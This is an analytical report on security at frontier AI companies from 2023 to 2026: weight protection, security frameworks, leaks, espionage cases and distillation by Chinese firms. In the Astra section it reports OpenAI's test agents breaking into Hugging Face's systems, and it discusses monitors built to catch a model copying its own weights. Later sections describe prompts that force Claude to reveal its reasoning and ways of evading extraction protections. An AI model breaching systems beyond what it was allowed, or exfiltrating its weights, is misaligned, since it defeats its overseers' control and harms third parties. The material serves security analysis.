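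Daniela Amodei gave the most direct reply to the alarm when she told the Times in June 2024 that Anthropic's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. Other companies' behaviour supported her view. Meta was giving its models away, and in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, it released one that it presented as competitive with the best closed models. A thief who took GPT-4 at its launch would have had a little over a year's use of it before a roughly comparable model was free.

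Her reply is a strong defence of how OpenAI judged the breach at the time, but it does not address Aschenbrenner's concern. He also was not very worried about GPT-4's weights; he was worried about later models and the methods that would produce them. The Star also reported that Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, made a similar point at an event in June 2024. She argued that even improbable outcomes should be taken seriously if their impact would be high.

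Another reply is that firms in every industry suffer breaches, so this one is weak evidence about AI companies in particular. Microsoft, with far more money and experience than OpenAI, had lost executives' emails to Russian hackers, and its president had just testified about a Chinese attack carried out through its systems. The OpenAI breach was also fairly small. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* relays the judgement of the technology news site TechCrunch that the hacker got little compared with what he might have reached, such as unfinished models or secret plans.

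If capable companies are breached regularly, the break-in does not prove that OpenAI was unusually careless. But it also follows that ordinary corporate security will not protect a model that its own developer considers dangerous, and Aschenbrenner said much the same. The frequency of breaches also does not explain why OpenAI told no investigators. Saunders did not think OpenAI was unique, and told the senators that the whole industry had an incentive to put speed first.

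Amodei's reply has held up poorly, as she partly conceded it might. In September 2024 Saunders told senators that o1, which OpenAI had announced days before, was the company's first model to show steps towards biological weapons risk, since it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat. The step was modest because such experts already know a great deal.

The change was much clearer by 2026. That July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote afterwards that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" (*The Defender's Window*). Amodei's 2024 statement about Anthropic's models would not be true of a model that can break into a real company. Such a model would be valuable to any intelligence service or criminal group that stole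 it. The thief could run it without the developer's monitoring and could try to train away its refusals.

OpenAI has since written that it is raising security standards for the places where it trains and tests models, at "great cost" and with delays to its research. This is evidence against the pessimists' most extreme claim, that companies never give up speed for safety. But part of the tightening, a pause in running its most capable models on some research tasks, came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and tightening security after a theft of weights would be too late.

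## 2025 and 2026: security measures at OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all tightened their security since 2024, and all three publish policies that require stronger protection for more dangerous models. None of the companies claims in its policy that it could stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. Anthropic said when it introduced its current standard that the standard did not cover such attackers. Google DeepMind mostly aims for a level of security meant to stop weaker attackers, and OpenAI does not specify which attackers it aims to stop.

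### OpenAI's clampdown in 2025

The first changes inside OpenAI became known the same way as the 2023 breach, through unnamed sources in a newspaper. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. Several articles relay the report, including SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

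The main change for researchers was "information tenting", which lets employees work on or discuss a project only if they have clearance for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, a model code-named Strawberry. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so it must have been using tenting by then.

Tenting addresses the weakness that the 2023 breach exposed, because a stolen login no longer gives access to every team's discussions. It resembles the code-named compartments of RAND's ISL3. But the tents may have been crude. One employee complained that "you either had everything or nothing", according to Design & Reuse, a trade publication for chip designers. If OpenAI had nothing like the edited summaries in RAND's Dr Chen example, anyone who legitimately needed a small part of a project had to be given access to all of it, which increased the number of logins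 that would expose the whole project if stolen.

To protect model weights, OpenAI adopted a "deny-by-default egress policy" that keeps systems off the internet unless someone approves the connection. The company also moved much of its proprietary technology onto offline computers and put fingerprint locks on some rooms in San Francisco. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that it had hired Dane Stuckey, former security chief of Palantir, a data company with many government customers.

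The clampdown reportedly sped up after DeepSeek released a model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building the model by distillation from OpenAI's own models, and DeepSeek has not publicly responded. Blocking outbound connections does not prevent distillation, which uses answers obtained through the service OpenAI sells. The episode may have made OpenAI more worried about Chinese rivals, but most of the reported measures guard against hackers and disloyal staff.

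OpenAI also can't keep the weights behind ChatGPT offline, because the servers that run them have to answer requests from the internet. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Isolation can therefore protect research and unreleased models much better than the models OpenAI sells.

### OpenAI's written commitments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, ties security to two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping novices make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of harm. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

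OpenAI's security practices for High models fill about a page and a half. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication on company-managed devices, and they may access only what their jobs require. Security staff must be on call around the clock. OpenAI also commits to simulated attacks on its own systems and regular outside audits.

Many of the other practices are closer to aims than to rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the appendix mostly principles and themes, such as "Zero Trust" (checking every user and device each time, even inside the company's network). The criticism is fair, since the appendix doesn't show how many people may copy a model's weights. OpenAI also "may" require extra approval for access, but doesn't commit to doing so.

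OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document written to satisfy new laws in California and Europe, is more specific. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It limits how fast staff can query a model's parameters through internal programs, screens employees and contractors, and restricts outgoing data by default where it runs models. Several of these measures resemble those on RAND's list for SL3. SL4 would also require encryption while the weights are in use, which the document does not mention.

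OpenAI names model weights, training data and customer data as examples of what this programme protects. It does not name algorithmic insights or internal discussions, which is odd because the hacker took that kind of material in 2023. The programme may well cover them, since the list is not exhaustive.

Neither document specifies how strong an attacker the measures should stop. The *Preparedness Framework* refers only to "external and internal adversaries", which could mean an amateur hacker or the Chinese Ministry of State Security. This wording is less informative than a promise to stop criminals, though it sounds broader, because no successful theft, by a state or anyone else, would contradict it.

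### Stricter rules for Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026. Over a few days, internal tests of Astra, an upcoming model, showed large gains in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The next day it announced tighter controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists measures including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights.

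OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the new network controls in more detail. They are meant to prevent an intruder who compromises a single program or supporting service from reaching the internet or another internal network. By then, OpenAI had also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, and begun to improve its collection of security logs.

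These improvements are sensible, but they also suggest what was missing. A year after the reported deny-by-default policy, OpenAI's research environment still had shared services and standing privileges that the company thought worth removing. Its AI agents had also reached Hugging Face's systems from a test in July. The policy may have applied only to some systems, or it may have had enough exceptions to weaken it.

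OpenAI designed most of the August measures to contain the model. Some also hinder human thieves, because it is hard to smuggle data out of a network that a model can't get out of. The most elaborate new safeguard does not. It is a set of automated monitors that examine what a model is doing and, where available, its written reasoning, so it would not detect an engineer copying the weight file onto a drive.

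Monitoring would not be enough without an egress limit, even against a model that tried to copy its own weights. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. In an hour, a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 450 gigabytes, which is about 43% of the 1.05-terabyte file used as an example earlier, or about 86% of a copy with four bits per weight.

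On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now encrypts Astra's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and has tightened access to them, though the card does not specify who can still open them.

The sequence shows a weakness in any policy that raises security when tests find a dangerous ability. OpenAI could test Astra only once its weights existed. While the model had that ability before 6 August, OpenAI was presumably still guarding it as a High model, and a thief who copied the weights then would have kept them. The framework partly addresses this by covering models that OpenAI *forecasts* will become Critical, but the company's account of August describes a reaction to test results.

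OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still promising the revision on 18 August, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the rewrite as under way. The AI Lab Watch post had pointed out the year before that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models, and OpenAI seems to have worked them out in the weeks when it needed them.

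### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic activated a stricter security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard, but it could no longer rule this out, mainly because of the information the model could provide about biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, meant to stop an attacker at any point from first entry to copying the model weights. Staff can run only approved programs on their computers, and changes to important systems go through a stricter review. Anthropic presents these as good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations.

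Another control is two-party authorisation, under which nobody can access the weights alone. It helps less when more people can approve requests. If a hacker again has a 1 percent chance of capturing any particular login, requiring a second one lowers the chance of success from 18 percent to under 2 percent when 20 people have access, but only from 95 percent to about 80 percent when 300 do. A hacker with one login might also trick a colleague into approving the request.

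The most distinctive control is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and has not published the rates, which would determine whether a theft took days or years. In its full report on ASL-3, Anthropic acknowledged that the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

ASL-3 has a stated target, namely sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Its scope included criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and the broad, untargeted campaigns that states run against many companies at once. It left out:

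- state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic
- employees whom a state has recruited or coerced
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request it
- a handful of non-state groups with state-like resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws

Anthropic added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 of its policy, which the company's list of versions dates to 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the ASL-3 standard. The timing makes it look as if the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. The exclusion was also large, because it left out the people who could most easily steal the weights, roughly the same kind of people as the engineers William Saunders described at OpenAI. RAND's SL3 covers insiders.

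Still, Anthropic wrote the exclusions down, so its customers and the public could tell that it did not claim to be safe from Chinese or Russian intelligence. OpenAI's documents did not make clear whether it claimed such protection.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was originally meant to tie stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, if a model crossed a certain threshold, the company had to introduce stricter protections, including against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not do so.

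Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed part of this mechanism. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. Anthropic therefore recommends RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop routine state operations, for the whole industry, but no longer requires it of itself regardless of what others do.

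Version 3 was stricter in one respect. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 measures continue to apply across Anthropic's models and that security must now also protect against insider threats. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against all insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The change closes at least some of the gap that version 2.2 opened.

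The argument about rivals is strong for weight theft when companies have equally capable models. A spy agency will steal from whichever company guards its model worst, so SL4 at one company achieves little if a competitor keeps an equally capable model at SL2. But during the months when one company has a clearly better model, spies can't steal that capability anywhere else, so the leader's own security matters a great deal.

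Anthropic also relied on RAND's finding that the strongest protection was out of reach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's announcement, paraphrases the finding to say that robust protection against state-level actors is "currently not possible". But RAND wrote those words about SL5. The finding is a good reason for a company not to promise SL5 on its own, but a much weaker reason to withdraw a promise of SL4.

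Anthropic issued four more versions. The latest as of early October was version 3.4, published on 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but outsiders who rely on a particular commitment have to keep checking that it is still there.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Since February 2025, Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability. At that time, it recommended SL2 for models that people could misuse, SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. The company considered research ability the most worrying because a thief could use such a model to build better ones.

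The current version, 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, raises the level for misuse to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, describes this as SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The additions include an insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and a search for intruders who may already be inside. This is a clear improvement on 2024, when Aschenbrenner read the company's own scale as placing it at the lowest level. Judging by the definition of SL2, however, 2+ is still not aimed at state intelligence services.

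Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to continue if it has reached the recommended security level or otherwise judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similarly capable models. If every company reasoned this way, each could justify weak security by citing the others.

OpenAI has a related provision with stricter conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. All three companies therefore make at least some of their protection depend on what competitors do. Aschenbrenner predicted this when he argued that no company would accept slower research unless the others did too.

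### Three policies compared

| Company | Attackers it claims to cover | Main measures it names | Outside verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries", with no strength specified | Encrypted weights; approval by several people; outgoing data restricted by default; stricter isolation for Astra | Regular audits against general security standards; penetration tests |
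| Anthropic | Sophisticated non-state attackers; insiders too since version 3 | Two-party authorisation; limits on outgoing data; approved programs only; more than 100 controls in all | Outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind | For misuse risks, SL2 attackers plus insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Insider-risk team; background checks; simulated attacks; search for hidden intruders | Penetration tests, without saying by whom; outside experts "as needed" |

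The last column is the weakest. Independent firms audit OpenAI under two standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 auditor examines whether the controls a company describes actually operated over several months, while ISO 27001 certifies that the company has a proper system for managing security. Thousands of ordinary companies hold both. Neither audit shows whether a crime syndicate, let alone a state, could steal the weights.

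Government tests of OpenAI's products give some idea of what such a check might find. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center's team found two previously unknown flaws, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. The team then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

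That result was good for both sides and shows what skilled outsiders can find in a system its makers had already tested. But the test covered a product, and the British part of the same programme covered safeguards against biological misuse. None of the three companies has published a comparable outside test of the defences around its weights, though they may have commissioned such tests privately. A full report would help attackers, but a reviewer could still publish brief findings, such as which class of attacker failed and how long the attempt lasted.

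### How close the companies are to stopping a state

No AI company has published its security level for everything it holds, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. The best-placed public estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on SL5. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier companies at around "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3", with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some companies much lower.

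She called this her own estimate and noted that none of it was publicly stated. She presumably based it on her contact with the companies' security staff, which would make it better informed than most opinions, though nobody else can check it. It may be generous, since she also said that companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upward.

*AI 2027*, a scenario about the next few years that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, gives a similar estimate. In early 2026, its leading American company is still at SL2, is working towards SL3, and has barely begun to build defences against states. The company is fictional, and its security level is as much a premise of the story as a measurement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also move in the same circles as Thiergart, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates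 would be.

Both estimates predate most of the measures described above. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 only days before Thiergart spoke, and OpenAI's clampdown became public weeks later. A fair guess for late 2026 is that the leading companies meet most of SL3 for their newest models and some of SL4, but this relies on controls that nobody outside the companies has tested. Even if it is right, they fall short of SL4, the level meant to withstand routine operations by a leading intelligence service. The weights of the best American model are more likely to attract a top-priority operation than a routine one.

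Insights are probably less well protected than the weights, since most of the measures the three companies describe in detail, such as encryption and limits on outgoing data, are meant to protect the weights.

### What SL5 would take

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, had about 40 members from across the industry in May 2025. She led it with Phil Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The group aimed to give American AI companies the *option* of deploying SL5 within three years, by about May 2028, a little sooner than RAND's rough estimate of five years from 2024. Thiergart thought the work needed to be done in one or two years, and said the companies were not on track.

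She argued that a company could reach SL4 alone but that SL5 would need the AI companies, the big cloud providers and the US government to work together. The main engineering principle is to make the systems radically simpler, since every extra component is another possible way in. This conflicts with how AI companies work, because they constantly add new software and their researchers expect to be able to try things.

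SL5 could slow research greatly. Thiergart considered the compartmentalisation of secret government programmes prohibitively expensive for an AI company, thought security clearances too slow to be workable, and doubted that engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She saw no time to bring the supply of chips and equipment to the United States, or to replace the many researchers who are not American citizens, and she wants new kinds of checks that would let foreign staff stay. She and Aschenbrenner both wanted SL5 but disagreed considerably about what it would look like. A year earlier, he had proposed clearances and isolated workplaces.

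Thiergart's list of unsolved problems included whether a company could sell access to a model at SL5 at all. If the weights have to stay on a completely isolated network, customers cannot send the model questions over the internet. A company might then keep its best model for internal research and sell a weaker one, giving up much of the revenue that pays for the research.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is a rare example of how much time and computing power security measures take, although these measures were well below SL5. The company stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release for two weeks, or about 4 percent of a year. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and kept some smaller experiments on hold after that. The new monitors use about 20 percent as much computing power as the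 work they monitor. So far this is in the range of the 10 percent slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting, but SL5 would require much stricter measures, and they would not end after a few weeks.

Governments could reduce the cost. Thiergart suggested public funding, as well as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given level of security. She also wanted the intelligence agencies to test the companies' defences by attacking them. That may be her most valuable proposal, because only a state service can realistically imitate another, and the tests would provide the outside verification that all three companies lack.

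One objection is that Chinese companies may soon have equally good models, leaving little to steal. Thiergart replies that sabotage would still be a threat. An intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to damage them, or to corrupt the training data so subtly that the model gets slightly worse without anyone noticing. Close rivals would have more reason to do this, especially once AI speeds up AI research and a delay of a few months could be decisive. Encryption alone would not prevent sabotage, and an egress limit would not help because it restricts only outgoing data.

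### When the attackers have AI too

RAND bases its attacker classes on budgets, and a capable AI model changes what a given budget can buy. Finding a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about) and turning it into a working attack has usually required hackers with rare skills. RAND's lone professional with $10,000 could hardly afford such an attack.

AI models have improved quickly at this work. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. When Thiergart spoke in May 2025, it was news that somebody had used an OpenAI model to find a single zero-day in Linux, the operating system on most servers.

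By September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could do far more. When experts directed it at a well-protected web browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer if a user opened a web file. In a well-protected operating system, Astra linked several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs, which had been disclosed too recently for Astra to have memorised them. It discovered two further zero-days during the test.

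The developer ran these tests itself, and they measure individual steps rather than a theft from a company whose security team is watching. But those steps are relevant to such a theft. An attack that works when an employee opens a web file can give an intruder access to almost any company's laptops, and from there to its messaging system. An intruder needs full control of a machine to get around its access rules.

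A model helps far less with the other things a state can do. It can't plant an employee, threaten somebody's family, tap a cable or walk into a data centre, although it might help write the messages an agent uses to approach a target. An amateur with Astra therefore has something like the technical skill of a much higher class of attacker, but lacks the people to carry out these other operations.

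This can weaken the companies' own claims, because a company that doesn't improve its security can fall from SL3 to SL2 as its attackers improve. Anthropic's original ASL-3 standard excluded non-state groups that could build new attacks from unknown flaws because there were so few of them. If a rented or stolen model can build such attacks, the exclusion covers many more groups, even if its wording stays the same.

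OpenAI tries to keep this ability away from attackers. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only selected testers had full access at launch. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed than a single one, but OpenAI has further filters and can close an account after the first few tries. A thief who stole the weights would face none of these obstacles, so a model like Astra is a more valuable target than earlier models and would be useful for the next theft.

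Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work before long, and it had Astra before any outsider did, so it could look for flaws in its own systems first. A company with the best model and enough staff to fix the flaws it finds may gain more from these tools than attackers do for a while. That advantage shrinks as comparable models spread. Meta released a free equivalent of GPT-4 16 months after the original, and a similar gap would make a free equivalent of Astra available around January 2028. One earlier case is a weak basis for a forecast, but that date is before the SL5 Task Force's target and more than a year before RAND's.

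## 2023 to 2026: other thefts, leaks and late disclosures

Some OpenAI employees feared in 2023 that China would steal the company's technology. Since then, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a closed AI model. But outsiders who had legitimate copies of weights leaked them, a Google engineer took documents, and Chinese companies allegedly copied American models by asking them millions of questions. Hardly any of this required breaking into the machines that hold the weights.

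### Copies in other people's hands

Both leaks that RAND counted in 2024 began with someone the developer had trusted with the model's weights. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get the weights back. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models.

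The miqu file was a compressed version, with each weight rounded to a few bits. RAND told companies to expect a thief to take weights in this form. Neither leaker needed any hacking skill. The cases are weak evidence about OpenAI's own defences, since by Altman's account it shared its most powerful weights only with Microsoft. But when a developer gives out copies of its weights, their security depends on the least careful person with access to a copy.

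Leaked access to a model does less lasting damage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted it to about 40 organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat were using the model the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

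In the Mythos case, one group's theft from a supplier helped a different group get into a restricted system weeks or months later. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's forum in 2023 could have found the same kind of lead.

Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access. Nothing suggests that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still revoke the group's access, whereas Meta could not stop people who had downloaded LLaMA from using it.

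### Documents and source code

The best-documented theft of AI secrets from an American company took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer.

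Ding uploaded a thousand files in 346 days, or about three a day, so a limit designed to stop a terabyte-sized file would never have blocked them. The original indictment alleged that he also disguised the files by pasting text into the notes program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Google has far more security staff than OpenAI had in 2023, and Ding's uploads overlapped with the break-in at OpenAI.

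Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he also founded a company in China called Zhisuan in 2023, and that one of its documents included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identity card at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

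In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that the theft will do so. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files between May 2022 and April 2023, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did not apply to a talent programme backed by that government until later in 2023.

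Chhabria then sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

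Prosecutors, a jury, a judge and the State Department have all examined whether Ding's theft served China, and they still disagree. OpenAI's executives decided without asking the FBI that their hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the Ding case shows that this question can be hard to settle even when investigators know the thief's name, employer and travel history.

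In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. Allegations in a civil suit are much weaker evidence than Ding's trade-secret convictions. But these concern an employee moving to a rival, which RAND added in 2026 to its list of ways to lose insights. This route involves no foreign state.

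Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left internal documents in a data store that anyone could reach. Fortune (2026) reported close to 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of Mythos that warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. A programmer quickly found it, and within hours people had copied it across GitHub, a code-sharing site. A similar leak had happened just over a year earlier.

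Anthropic called the leak "human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. But the code gave competitors a look at dozens of finished, unreleased features, such as an assistant that keeps working while its user is idle. The loss was still modest, because outside developers had already figured out much of how the tool worked, and the leaked code did not include the model.

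By then Anthropic had operated its ASL-3 controls for ten months. Those controls mainly protect weights, and a company is unlikely to publish a terabyte file by accident in a software update, so the two mistakes don't show that the controls failed. But they do support the suspicion that AI companies guard their weights much better than their plans and code.

### Copying a model by questioning it

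If Anthropic's figures are right, Chinese companies took far more from Anthropic through its commercial service than anyone is known to have taken by breaking in. In October 2026 it accused at least seven Chinese developers of secretly distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the numbers for four of them. The last column is each total divided by the number of days.

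| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June to July | 56,000 |

The companies especially wanted Claude's reasoning. A model trained to imitate Claude can learn more from the working of a mathematics problem than from the answer alone, because the method may carry over to other problems. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its internal reasoning before it answered. Alibaba then used the records to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot got around protections against extracting Claude's reasoning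 by replaying material from one session in another.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their own users' questions to Claude. Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers and thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model. This gave those customers better answers and supplied Moonshot with realistic questions, which are hard to invent in bulk.

It probably also made the copying harder to detect. At the peak, Alibaba sent almost three million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock, which no human would do. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 questions in ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. An ordinary customer might ask more than that, so Anthropic would have needed some other clue, such as shared payment details or similar text.

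An egress limit does not prevent this kind of imitation, however much text leaves. If Claude's replies to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, or about four kilobytes of text, they would total roughly 600 gigabytes. That is more than the four-bit copy of the weights in the earlier example, but the replies would not contain the weights. The imitator still needs its own base model, chips and engineers, and its model resembles the original only in the areas its questions covered.

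The US government has made the same accusation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly by actors based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the claim "pure slander".

In September the NSA, CISA (which protects civilian government networks) and the FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, carried out partly through "transfer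 stations", grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Parts of the agencies' document are careless, although the agencies know more than outsiders do. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they did not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt for free, so Moonshot did not need a covert campaign to use it.

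Government awareness is also a much weaker charge than government direction. A ministry may know that companies are breaking an American supplier's terms of use and not mind. The practice is not limited to Chinese companies either. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

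Defences against distillation seem to help without stopping it. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found it too well defended, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Yet the agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists countermeasures the agencies recommend, including varying the answers, shortening the reasoning and quietly switching suspected copiers to a weaker model. If a provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer will get worse answers without being told.

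Some capability evidently reached Chinese developers before Aschenbrenner's deadline of June 2026, mostly through the access that AI developers sell to their models. The shielded rooms and isolated data centres he proposed would not have closed this route. A developer can close it completely only by no longer selling access to its best models.

### How soon the public heard

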